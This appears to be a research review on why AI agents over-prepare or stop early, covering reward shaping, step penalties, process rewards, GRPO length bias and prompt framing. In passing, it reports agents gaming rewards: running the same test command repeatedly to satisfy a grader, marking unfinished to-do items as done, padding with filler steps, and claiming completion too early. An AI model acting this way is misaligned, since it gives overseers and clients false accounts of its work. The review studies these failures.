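Early stopping is at least as well documented as over-preparation. Some agents in the coding evidence submitted incomplete programs, and Lin's agents stopped early on a much larger project. The differences between models are also inconsistent. OpenAI's models were the ones that drifted into spreadsheets in the Village, yet GPT-5.2 kept its focus best at Cursor, and GPT-5.5 did less than Claude on the island.

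### Do both failures come from not knowing when the goal is met?

Kozobarich proposes that agents can do too much or stop too soon because they have no dependable sign that they have achieved the goal and rely on substitutes instead. An agent might treat a complete set of documents as success, or assume that a website helps someone because it loads. This fits the value-of-one-more-hour test, since an agent can't judge what another hour would add if it doesn't know how good its work is.

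Cursor's experience gives the idea some support. Lin's first design with separate roles included a judge, an agent that decided whether the work was complete or needed another round. A later version removed the judge and let one lead agent plan, supervise, edit and decide when to stop. That agent again claimed completion too early, and it also behaved oddly in other ways, such as going to sleep at random. But Lin blames the number of jobs the agent had, and the final design worked well without a judge. Removing the judge may therefore not have caused the early stopping.

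Other cases fit the proposal less well. The agents running a fundraiser had an obvious measure of success in the amount of money raised, but they still concentrated on verification. The agents that rebuilt programs could compare their output with the original's at any time, but nearly all of them stopped before the job was complete. Both groups had a usable measure of success and either ignored it or didn't check it often enough.

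The proposal also doesn't explain which way an agent will err. Uncertainty about whether the goal is met should make some agents stop too early and others too late, which is roughly what we see, but it gives agents no reason to favour preparation over delivery. One possible reason, in the Village, is that a new document appears as soon as an agent writes it, whereas an email to a charity may get no answer for days. An agent that judges its progress by visible results will therefore tend to choose documents, even if it has no preference for documents themselves.

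Pressure to keep working could also lead agents to over-prepare. The Village runs for a fixed number of hours a day, and the organizers push idle agents back to work. They also note that even the better agents often become less effective once the most obvious tasks are done. An agent that has done everything it can think of, or is waiting for replies, looks like it quit early if it is allowed to stop, but if a reminder tells it to continue, it may write another guide and look like it is over-preparing. Claude Opus 4.6, reflecting on its time in the Village, wrote that "The path of least resistance is to keep posting."

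Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same fundraiser many times with fresh agents. Half the agents would see the current donation total at every step, and half of each group would be allowed to stop whenever they liked. If the main problem is that agents can't tell whether they are succeeding, showing the total should reduce both paperwork and early stopping. If the paperwork is mostly filler, agents allowed to stop should produce less of it, whether or not they can see the total.

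## Training rewards as a cause

A reward that doesn't penalise extra steps, or that gives credit for them, could teach a model to keep preparing after its client would want it to stop. This can also happen with a correct reward, as it did in Keys and Chests, where the agent collected useless keys. Several recent experiments changed the reward and counted what the agents then did.

### When extra steps cost nothing

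Suppose a correct result is worth $100 to a client, who pays 50 cents for each step the agent takes. After k preparatory steps, the agent's chance of success is

p(k) = 0.9 − 0.5e^(−k/10).

The chance of success starts at 40% and approaches 90%. After k steps, one more raises it by about p′(k) = 0.05e^(−k/10), so the client wants the agent to stop at the break-even point, p′(k) = 0.005. The agent reaches that point after 23 steps, with an 85% chance of success.

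If training rewards only success, extra steps carry no penalty, so the best policy is to prepare until the agent hits its limit. With a limit of 100 steps, the 77 steps after step 23 raise the chance of success from 85% to 90%. That increase is worth $5 to the client, but the steps cost $38.50. After paying for all 100 steps, the client is left with $40 on average, the same as with no preparation. If the agent had stopped at step 23, the client would have been left with $73.50 on average.

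However, the reward gives the agent only a weak incentive to take the later steps. The 61st step raises the chance of success by about one in 8,500, an effect that would hardly show in training amid chance differences between attempts. Training that rewards only success should therefore teach the agent to take the first few dozen steps and leave it nearly indifferent to the rest. A habit of taking more could have another cause and persist because the reward doesn't discourage it. If long preparation makes the agent run out of budget or lose track of what it has read, the chance of success, p(k), eventually falls, and the reward for success then discourages over-preparation without a separate penalty.

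Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found the predicted rise in tool use when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to solve maths problems with Python. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. They then continued training but subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct answer. Across three sets of test problems, the resulting model used 1.7 rounds instead of 5.1, and its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. A 32-billion-parameter version went from 2.8 rounds to 1.1 with no loss of accuracy.

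A correct answer earned 1 before the deduction and a wrong one earned −1. For a model that usually gets the answer right, another call was worth making only if it raised the chance of success by at least about 2.5 percentage points. Most of the calls that disappeared evidently raised it by less. Not all of them were preparation, because a Python call can be the calculation the problem asks for, but the same reasoning applies to any step that carries no penalty.

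A second explanation, from Zeng and colleagues, is that models underestimate what they can do without tools. They trained models to prefer correct answers that used few tool calls over answers that used many, and one model's calls fell by 83% while its accuracy rose. But the training directly discouraged calls, so we can't tell from the result whether the model had misjudged its ability.

In a comparison of finished models, those from leading companies averaged 0.53 tool calls on easy problems, while four smaller models that researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.10. Either rewarding only success doesn't always lead to overuse of tools, or the leading companies also penalise steps.

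Other experiments found no such rise. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers and scored only the finished edit. Tool calls fell from 61 to 52 per task, though the model looked at more than twice as many video frames. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question. *OpenReward* (2025) reports that an outcome reward alone led to "lazy searching", meaning too little preparation. These results fit the theoretical model above if further steps did little to improve success, but they count against a general rule that rewarding only success makes agents prepare too much.

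Rewarding an agent for correct answers can leave useless steps in place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which typically called for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which typically called for Python. They put a meaningless tag that looked like a web index entry in front of every factual question. When they later put the tag in front of easy maths problems, the agent searched the web on 40% of them, compared with 1% without it. The agent was about as accurate either way (83% and 84%), so a reward for correct answers did little to discourage the searches.

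This only happened with search, which the agent had learned to use well. Tags that suggested programming caused hardly any needless Python calls, probably because the agent had made little progress on the maths. If the same thing happens in larger agents, preparatory steps that have often worked are the most likely to become automatic. But the agent rarely searched on maths problems without the tag, so it had learned to search in response to the tag rather than on every task.

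### Charging for steps

In the example of the $100 result, a developer could solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 for success and deducting 0.005 for each step. Training would then favour stopping at step 23. Yang and colleagues instead deducted 0.5 for each call that a second language model judged unnecessary, and the agent then searched on 0.2% of the tagged maths problems.

Penalties can also make agents prepare too little. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that a continuous penalty on length reduced the median number of turns from 10 to 7 for an agent learning to judge computer code, and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

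Researchers therefore often penalize extra work only when the agent could clearly have done with less. In the final version of *Beyond the Verdict*, the penalty applies to an attempt only if it did well, it was long compared with other top-scoring attempts at the same problem, and at least a quarter of all attempts got the top score. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, penalizes length only in successful attempts. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest searches that have led to a correct answer and penalizes searches beyond that number. These rules avoid penalizing long attempts at hard problems, but an agent that prepares at length and then fails also gets no penalty for the preparation.

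At least one company charges for steps in an agent it sells. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the model for its coding agent. The length penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, so later steps cost less than earlier ones. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, a step after 99 units of effort costs a tenth as much as the first. Cursor wants quick answers to easy requests and longer thought on hard ones, and reports that the penalty taught the model efficient habits such as making several tool calls at once. But the charge is weakest in long runs, which give an agent the most room to over-prepare.

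Long attempts are expensive to train on, so developers would want to shorten them even if every step were useful to the client. The popularity of such penalties therefore doesn't prove that agents over-prepare without them.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Developers use reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, when success is so rare early in training that an agent has almost nothing to learn from. This can go wrong because the agent can earn reward from those steps, which it can't do when steps merely carry no penalty.

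Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen's slide presentation *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) contains a simplified version. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. If the agent can ride a lap of two moves toward the goal and two away from it, each lap subtracts 4 and adds 6, for a net gain of 2. With enough time, the agent earns more reward by riding in circles than by reaching the goal.

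Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that removes this profit. The developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that measures how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the usual discount per step. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

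The middle terms cancel because the agent gains the potential of each state when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. If the potential at the end of the task is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every route from that start therefore earns the same total bonus, so the best policy for the original reward is still the best one. A single step in a loop may still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the loop can't increase the total.

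Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus for moving between states is safe in every task. A developer who uses a different form has to rely on knowledge of the task.

For a coding agent, the potential might be 0.1 for each relevant file it has read. With no discounting, an agent that reads five such files gains 0.5 in bonuses and loses 0.5 when it submits its patch. Rereading a file adds nothing. The bonuses give the agent early feedback that it is on the right track, but they cancel out by the end, so reading increases its total reward only if it makes a correct patch more likely.

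Even if a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, the agent may not learn that policy, as the title of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) suggests. The paper separates the bonus into a part for progress and a part that comes only from discounting, and the second part can reward an agent for doing nothing. Suppose the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.99. An agent that stands still at the start receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 at every step. Waiting also delays the bonus of 1 for reaching the goal, which reduces its discounted value by exactly what the agent gained. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal may learn only that standing still is rewarded.

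### Step rewards for language models

Developers who train language models on intermediate steps often use a process reward, which scores each step, or a rubric, which gives points for a list of desired features. These scores usually don't have the form that Ng and colleagues require, because points already given are never subtracted later. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that direct rewards for actions such as checking or revising can change the best policy so that it includes unnecessary steps. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a model gets credit for each tool call that matches one in a reference solution. Making more calls raises the chance of a match, so the method needs a separate penalty for excess calls.

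Some newer methods come closer to rewarding only progress. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards coding agents for changes in a potential, which is a score for the current state of the task. The score rises when an agent opens a relevant file for the first time or repairs a test. Rereading a file that the agent has already seen in full earns nothing. An agent that breaks working code to collect the reward for repairing it first loses points for the break.

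*Tev* (2026) also rewards changes in potential, but by design it lets the agent keep the potential it has at the end. The agent therefore gains nothing by going in circles, but it still earns part of the reward if it completes the work and never submits it. Submitting successful work earns strictly more, so an agent that is sure its work will pass has no reason to hold it back.

The clearest failure occurred when Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models on maths problems with a process reward, which scores each step, and the standard method of adding up those scores. In one example, a response had three steps of thinking about the problem, then six steps of solving it, some of them wrong. The thinking steps scored well and the wrong steps scored badly, so training made the thinking more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely. The researchers call this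 "only thinking, not solving". Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training.

One remedy is to value a response by its worst step. Ten thinking steps that score 0.5 each add up to 5, but their lowest score is 0.5, so the model gains nothing by adding more. With this change, the average score rose to 49.3. The process reward also caused the opposite failure. In some runs the model put everything into one very long step, and in others it wrote only something like "Thank you", which the reward model scored highly because it couldn't detect that nothing else would follow.

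*ScalePRM* (2025) found a similar problem with two ways of rewarding individual steps. In both, the number of steps and the training reward rose together.

The best experiment on agents that use tools is the one on film trailers. For each turn, Zhao and colleagues had another language model score the agent's action, and they added this score to the reward for the finished edit. They then compared three versions of the training:

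| Training reward | Tool calls per task | Runs that hit a limit | Average score of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished edit only | 52 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Finished edit plus a constant step reward | 166 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Finished edit plus a step reward that falls to zero | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With the constant step reward, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before it committed to an edit. This over-preparation resembles the behaviour of the agents in *AgenticVBench* that used up their budgets on transcripts. Late in training, the step scores kept rising while the scores of the finished edits fell.

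Training compared each turn's score with scores at the same point in other attempts at the task, so the agent had to produce higher-scoring turns and couldn't gain simply by taking more of them. The judge probably gave higher scores to turns in which the agent inspected the material than to turns in which it committed to a choice, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this directly.

Some of the extra preparation was useful. On the longest type of task, which involved sound and transitions, the agent did better with even the constant step reward than with none (0.239 against 0.201). When the step reward fell to zero partway through training, the final agent still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on finished edits, and its average score was higher. A step reward may therefore help a model learn to prepare, provided the developer removes it before the model learns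 to prepare without finishing the work.

A model can keep a habit after the reward that produced it is removed. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, some models trained first with rewards for using tools and then only with a reward for accuracy. They continued to make three to five tool calls per question, while models that had never received the tool rewards made about one. We can't tell from the number of calls whether the models had come to value the tools in themselves or had only learned a routine.

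These experiments show that rewarding steps can cause over-preparation. However, they used small models trained for the purpose, so extending the result to the agents people use every day is an inference.

### Curiosity and the television

Another way to help an agent when success is rare is to reward it for encountering something new. In one popular version, the agent predicts what it will see next and earns a reward when it is wrong. It should then explore unfamiliar places, where its predictions are poor, and eventually come across the goal.

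*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) uses a thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem to explain how rewarding an agent for prediction errors fails. An agent is looking for a valuable item in a maze that also contains a television, and each press of the remote switches to a random channel. With ten equally likely channels, even the best possible prediction is wrong nine times in ten, however long the agent has been watching. The television therefore keeps producing rewards after the agent has learned to predict the maze, and the agent ends up changing channels forever. Savinov and Lillicrap compare this to procrastination.

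The same thing happened in a simulated maze in which agents carried a laser-like gadget that was useless for their task. An agent rewarded for surprise spent its time firing the gadget at the walls, because it couldn't predict exactly what the marks would look like.

Savinov and Lillicrap propose rewarding an agent only for reaching views that are far from those it has already seen. The agent stores views in memory during the episode, and a neural network estimates how many steps separate the current view from the stored ones. The agent earns a reward only if that number is large. Changing the channel takes one press, so it soon stops earning rewards, and running in circles stops earning them after the first lap. In tests, this agent explored the maze instead of marking the walls.

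The television is a distraction because watching it doesn't prepare the agent for anything. Reading could have the same effect if a developer rewarded a research agent for finding new information, since the web offers far more new material than any television. Rewarding only what is hard to reach might not be enough, because a page at the end of a long chain of links may still have nothing to do with the report. The potential in *SWE-MILE* avoids this problem by counting only relevant files, but this works only when someone already knows which files are relevant.

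Developers can also encourage exploration without rewarding novelty. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a small penalty for actions that the environment didn't allow. These agents repeated fewer observations, explored more widely and later succeeded more often than otherwise identical agents without the penalty. This suggests that some apparent exploration is only repeated failure, and that discouraging it needn't reduce useful preparation.

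It is unclear whether deployed language-model agents are trained with any reward for novelty, so the noisy television example is better evidence of what such a reward could do than of what causes over-preparation now.

### Why wrong answers can grow longer

A quirk in the arithmetic of training can favour length even when the reward is correct. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has a model answer each question several times. It makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The original version averages the adjustment over the length of each answer, so an answer with n tokens and an advantage of A over the average contributes

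A/n

for each token.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that dividing the advantage, A, by an answer's length teaches the model to make its wrong answers longer. If two wrong answers both have A = −1, one with 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one with 1,000 tokens gets only 0.001. Among correct answers, training favours shorter ones, because they get a larger reward per token.

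An agent that reads a lot before failing would likewise get a smaller penalty per token it wrote than one that failed quickly. But this effect applies only to worse-than-average attempts. It also favours any kind of length, including repetition and long-winded explanation, so it gives a model no particular reason to choose notes over a finished result.

The remedy is to stop dividing by each answer's length. Cursor did this for Composer 2, so dividing by length can't be why that agent takes more steps than it needs. Zhao and colleagues averaged over all the agent's tokens instead of over each attempt separately, so it doesn't explain their results either.

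Later studies suggest that the effect is real but fairly small. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct answers, as the explanation predicts. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO increased the average length of wrong answers on 100 school maths problems from 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than correct ones under GRPO, but this is weaker evidence because hard questions lead to both long answers and mistakes.

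The direction of the effect can also depend on the training method. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect matters little in GRPO, because the adjustments for correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a related method that adjusts each response as a whole, the adjustments for correct answers outweigh the others and responses get shorter. An increase from 281 to 295 tokens is also far too small to explain why an agent would spend its whole budget on reading, and none of these studies measured how agents prepare.

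### Graders who reward visible effort

People sometimes judge work by how much effort it seems to have taken, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. A grader who does this may give a higher score to an agent that made a careful plan, read many files and kept detailed notes, even if the result is no better. Training would then strengthen the planning and note-taking. A second model trained to imitate the grader would pass on the same preference.

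Length is the simplest sign of effort. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because the model scoring it associates length with quality. The example illustrates how a reward can go wrong but does not measure how often graders make this mistake.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) provides better evidence, from a model that learned to write critiques. At first the researchers rewarded the model for covering the points that human critics had made. It learned to produce far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. The researchers then used a measure that also accounted for unnecessary points. Late in a longer training run, the model repeated identical critiques, and the reward for the critiques rose while the reward for the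 final result fell.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward under which a language model checks whether a coding agent has made repeated attempts to fix a problem. The agent can pass this check by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The paper proposes adding a separate program that detects repeated or empty commands and can only deduct points, so the agent can't increase its reward by satisfying it.

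Rewarding both effort and the final result doesn't always help if the effort bonus doesn't depend on the result. *OpenReward* trained a model to evaluate long pieces of work and rewarded it for using search tools only when its final judgement was correct. Without that condition, the model searched too much. Even a bonus that depends on success can be too broad. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image tool increased both helpful and harmful calls to the tool.

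A model that judges steps won't necessarily favour effort, because its instructions affect what it rewards. Yang and colleagues used a judge that decided whether each call was necessary, and this almost eliminated needless searches. The judge in the film-trailer experiment scored how good each turn was, and the agent ended up making three times as many tool calls. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to the judges' instructions.

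Cursor's training directly addresses visible preparation by penalizing the agent for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The agent can avoid the penalty by doing the work, making fewer lists, or marking unfinished items as done. Only the first two are good for the client, and a grader who looks only at the list can't tell whether the items marked as done were actually finished.

Researchers could measure whether graders prefer effort itself by giving them the same finished patch with either a short transcript or one padded with plausible but useless reading. If the padded version scored higher, the graders would be rewarding effort. Training a model on each set of scores would then show whether that preference changes how much the model prepares. Without such experiments on the models people use, we can only guess whether rewards explain the differences between model families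 in the AI Village.

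## Task framing as a cause

A client can change an AI agent's budget, instructions and goal, but not how its developer trained it. Several studies have made such changes while keeping the model the same, and some of the changes more than doubled the number of steps agents took. It is less clear how many of the extra steps were useful.

### A budget of twelve turns

Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent by Launching a Wild Code*, gave four models the same jobs with and without a budget. They built an agent that can read a code repository and take notes on it but can't change it. Its jobs included describing a project's architecture and tracing how one feature works. Each model did four kinds of job in six repositories under four conditions, for a total of 384 runs. In the budget condition, they told the agent in its prompt that it had 12 turns and that each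 turn used up some of its budget, then reminded it as the budget ran down.

With the budget, all four models took fewer turns, opened fewer files and read fewer lines. Three of them also wrote more reasoning per turn, so they may have replaced some reading with reasoning. The drop was partly because the agents followed instructions in the later reminders to stop exploring and conclude from the best evidence they had. It is more useful to ask whether their answers got worse.

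Three other language models graded the conclusions on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for relevance to the task stayed between 0.608 and 0.632 in all four conditions. The score for stopping at a suitable point fell from 0.715 to 0.633 with the budget. If the agents could skip much of the reading and still give about equally relevant answers, some of that reading was probably over-preparation.

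The grades are weak evidence, though. One model, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.174 for relevance, so its answers had little room to get worse. When a person rated a sample of 50 conclusions, the graders' relevance scores agreed fairly well with that person's ratings (a correlation of 0.61), their stopping scores agreed less well (0.32), and their scores for whether the evidence supported a conclusion didn't agree at all. A relevant answer can also be wrong, and these jobs produced no patch to test for errors.

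The job descriptions encouraged exploration, so the runs without a budget weren't neutral either. The description for tracing a feature included the line "Constantly getting structure overviews of files is recommended". Such instructions may have caused some of the reading that the budget removed.

Agents in another condition were told to treat anything they already knew about a project as weak intuition and to base their conclusions on what they found in the repository. They took about as many turns as usual and read about as many files and lines, so asking agents for better evidence doesn't always make them search more.

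Making it harder to finish had a much larger effect. In 24 further runs with GPT-4.1, Zhuo and Liu added a coach, a second model that could send hints and reject attempts to conclude. The average run grew from 18.8 turns to 48.1. The agent looked at file outlines nearly 14 times per run instead of three, and late in its runs it repeatedly tried and failed to conclude. The graders judged 10 of the 24 conclusions well supported without the coach, but only 3 of 24 with it. Even if those grades are unreliable, the extra turns may be filler, like the paperwork that idle agents in the AI Village may have produced in response to reminders.

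### Raising the reasoning effort

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 programming tasks, twice at each of four settings. The average run grew from 31 actions at the lowest setting to 54 at the highest. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 16.5 to 27.8 actions.

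Exploring and reading made up 55% of the added actions, compared with about 46% of all actions at the lowest setting. The agent also changed files more often, 8.3 times per run instead of 5.4. It ran the project's tests only slightly more often, 5.4 times instead of 4.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So somewhat more of the extra effort went into preparation than into anything else.

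Most of the increase came from the step between the two highest settings, which added 14.6 actions. Moving from the lowest setting to the second highest added 8.5. GPT-5.5 showed a similar increase in a simpler scaffold, from 24 actions at medium effort to 43 at the highest.

We can't tell from this experiment whether the extra reading helped, because Badertdinov and Golubev don't report success rates for each setting. They checked for an "unproductive tail", meaning actions after the last useful edit or passing test, and found no clear change. But that measure covers only the end of a run, so it wouldn't count unnecessary files an agent read before its first edit.

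OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns that higher effort can make results worse, because the agent may overthink or search unnecessarily when instructions conflict, tools are open-ended or stopping criteria are weak. It gives no figures, but the warning makes sense, since a higher setting lets the agent take more steps and a weak stopping rule gives it little reason to stop early.

### Instructions to be thorough

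The wording of a prompt can have the same effect. *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) describes a standing instruction in Cursor that told models to be thorough and get the full picture when gathering information. This worked well with older models, which needed the encouragement, but it often made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks when the model already knew enough. After Cursor softened the wording, GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search.

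OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 says the model is thorough by default when it gathers context. It suggests telling the model to stop searching once it can name exactly what to change, or once about 70% of the top results point to the same area. A stricter version allows at most two tool calls and lets the model go ahead even if its answer might not be fully correct. This matters because an agent that has to be certain can nearly always justify another search. The guide also includes a prompt to keep the model from stopping too early, which tells it to continue until it is sure it has solved the user's problem.

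Later models needed different advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 uses far fewer tokens on easy requests, so changing the model solved some of the problems developers had been using prompts to fix. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends a "retrieval budget" for ordinary questions. The model should make one broad search and search again only for a specific reason, such as a missing fact, and not to improve the phrasing or add examples.

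With GPT-6 Astra, the excess work seems to have moved to the end of the job. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says the model tends to test small code changes more broadly than they require. It suggests running the required checks, then testing further only if there is a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern.

The same guide says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, and one of its sample prompts tells the model not to stop at proposing a plan. An agent that hands over a plan is no more useful to a client who wanted finished work than one that keeps reading, although asking a question can take less time than correcting a wrong guess. The guide also recommends checking skills and AGENTS.md files for unwanted instructions, since GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to them. This fits the earlier evidence that instruction files can add exploration without improving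 results.

The advice for Claude models is similar. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting Guide* (2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's advice, says that at high effort the model may spend more time planning, checking and expanding its context. Anthropic itself warns that Fable 5 behaves differently enough from Opus 4.8 that developers may need to change their prompts.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The deleted instructions could still have affected how much the models read, which a test of the finished code wouldn't necessarily detect.

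These guides are companies' descriptions of their own products, and they don't report how often the problems occur. But a company has little reason to invent a fault in a model it is selling, so the guides are decent evidence that over-preparation happens and that wording affects it. They also describe models that ask too many questions or stop too soon, so they aren't evidence that models generally err in one direction.

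### Scaffolds and notes against forgetting

The scaffold can also change how much an agent does. On Badertdinov and Golubev's 110 tasks, Opus 4.8 at the second-highest effort setting averaged 33 actions in a simple scaffold and 40 in Claude Code. Reading files made up nearly the same share of those actions in both (26% and 24%). Zhuo and Liu gave GPT-4o one job with three sets of standing instructions, each based on a different coding assistant, and it took 28, 33 and 58 turns. They ran each version only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

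Limited memory gives agents a more specific reason to prepare, because an agent that may forget what it has learned has good reason to write it down. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. When the window fills up, the scaffold has to drop or summarise earlier material. In Zhuo and Liu's experiment, the scaffold tended to drop older exploration first, and they suspect this made some agents drift away from their goal.

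Suppose a note costs *c* tokens to write and read back, and would save *r* tokens of repeated work if the agent forgot. If the chance of forgetting is *p*, the note is worth writing when

*pr* > *c*.

If an agent has used 30,000 tokens to work out how a shop handles refunds, writing a 500-token note is worthwhile when the chance of forgetting and having to repeat the work is above one in 60. A second note that restates the first would save almost no tokens.

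A short context window makes forgetting more likely, so a rational agent will write more notes. Notes also take up a larger share of a short window even if the agent's habits stay the same. If the agent starts each window by reading a 2,000-token note and ends it by writing another of the same length, the notes use 4,000 tokens per window. That is 2% of a 200,000-token window, 20% of a 20,000-token window, and half of an 8,000-token window.

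An agent that puts as much work into notes as into the problem may be responding sensibly to a small context window. It is over-preparing if much shorter notes would have been enough, if the scaffold already saves the same information, or if it would have finished the job before the window filled up.

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly recommend notes that are closely tied to the work. For jobs that outlast one context window, Anthropic suggests that Claude begin each new window by reviewing a progress file, a list of tests and the log of saved code changes. It also warns against running out of context with a lot of unsaved work. Saving code is a useful precaution because it protects part of the deliverable itself. In its advice for GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends that summaries of earlier context include details such as completed actions, unresolved obstacles and the next concrete goal.

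To test whether an agent writes notes only in case it forgets something, an experimenter could give it a context window much larger than the task needs and tell it so. If that is its only reason, it should write far fewer notes. If it writes just as many, it is probably following a habit, or it might value the notes for themselves.

### One task with four framings

An agent that has to make a failing unit test (an automatic check on one piece of code) pass can tell when it has finished, unlike the agents in the AI Village whose goal was to reduce poverty. But the two tasks also differ in almost every other way, so comparing them wouldn't show how much the test matters. A better comparison would use the same task and change only how we present it.

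Suppose an online shop's checkout page takes six seconds to load, and its owner asks an agent for help.

An agent might be asked to "improve our checkout" with no budget. It has to decide what counts as an improvement, so it should look around and compare a few options, but the task doesn't specify when to stop. The agent could write a report on ten possible changes, which would look like progress and might even be what the owner wanted.

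An agent told to "improve our checkout" in 40 steps has to choose what to improve and leave enough steps to make at least one change. It risks spending all 40 on choosing.

An agent might be told to "make the page load in under two seconds, as measured by this script" and given no budget. It can make a change, run the script and find out at once whether the change worked, and it can stop when the page is fast enough. But if it can't get below two seconds, nothing stops it from studying the code indefinitely.

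With the same two-second goal and a budget of 40 steps, the agent can use the script to check whether it has succeeded and the budget to decide when to give up. This framing leaves the least room for over-preparation and the most for preparing too little. For example, the agent might use the first trick that passes the script, even if it breaks the page for some customers.

The five explanations for lengthy preparation predict different responses to these changes:

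| Why the agent prepares at length | If the goal becomes testable | If the agent gets a budget |
|---|---|---|
| It prepares rationally | Less preparation, because trying a change is now informative | Less preparation, with the least useful steps going first |
| It values preparation itself | Little change | Less preparation, but perhaps still no finished work |
| It avoids the hard part | Little change if the fix is just as hard | Little change until the limit is near |
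| Training rewarded preparation | Depends on whether training used testable goals | Depends on whether training limited or penalised steps |
| The task invited it | A large drop | A large drop |

Counting steps won't show whether an agent prepared because preparing was rational or because the task's wording invited extra work, since both explanations predict much the same pattern. Comparing checkout pages made with and without a budget that reduces preparation might help tell them apart. The page made with less preparation should be worse on average if the preparation was rational, and about as good if the wording merely invited it.

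Other changes would help test the remaining explanations. To test for avoidance, an experimenter could keep the framing fixed and make the repair easier, for instance by supplying a ready-made faster component. An agent that was avoiding a hard repair should then start it sooner. If the agent valued reading for its own sake, it should keep reading even after learning that the rest of the code has no effect on loading time.

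### Separating framing from training

The most direct way to separate the causes is to vary both in one experiment. Researchers would take versions of a model saved at different points in its training (checkpoints) and give each one the same task with and without a budget. They would then test whether the budget's effect depends on the checkpoint (a statistical interaction).

Suppose these are the average numbers of preparatory steps:

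| | No budget | Visible budget |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10 | 8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 30 | 12 |

Training added 20 steps when the agent had no budget but only 4 when it had one. The budget removed 2 steps before training and 18 after it. The agent takes 30 steps only when it has had this training and has no budget, so neither factor alone explains the result. Training would be the main cause if the trained model had still taken 28 steps with a budget. If both checkpoints had taken 30 steps without a budget and 12 with one, framing would be the main cause, because this stage of training would have made no difference.

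Researchers have done each half of this experiment. Zhuo and Liu changed the budget, and Badertdinov and Golubev changed the effort setting, both while keeping the models fixed. The film-trailer experiment changed the training reward on a fixed kind of task, though with one small model. Another group compared checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 but measured instrumental convergence in written answers rather than preparation.

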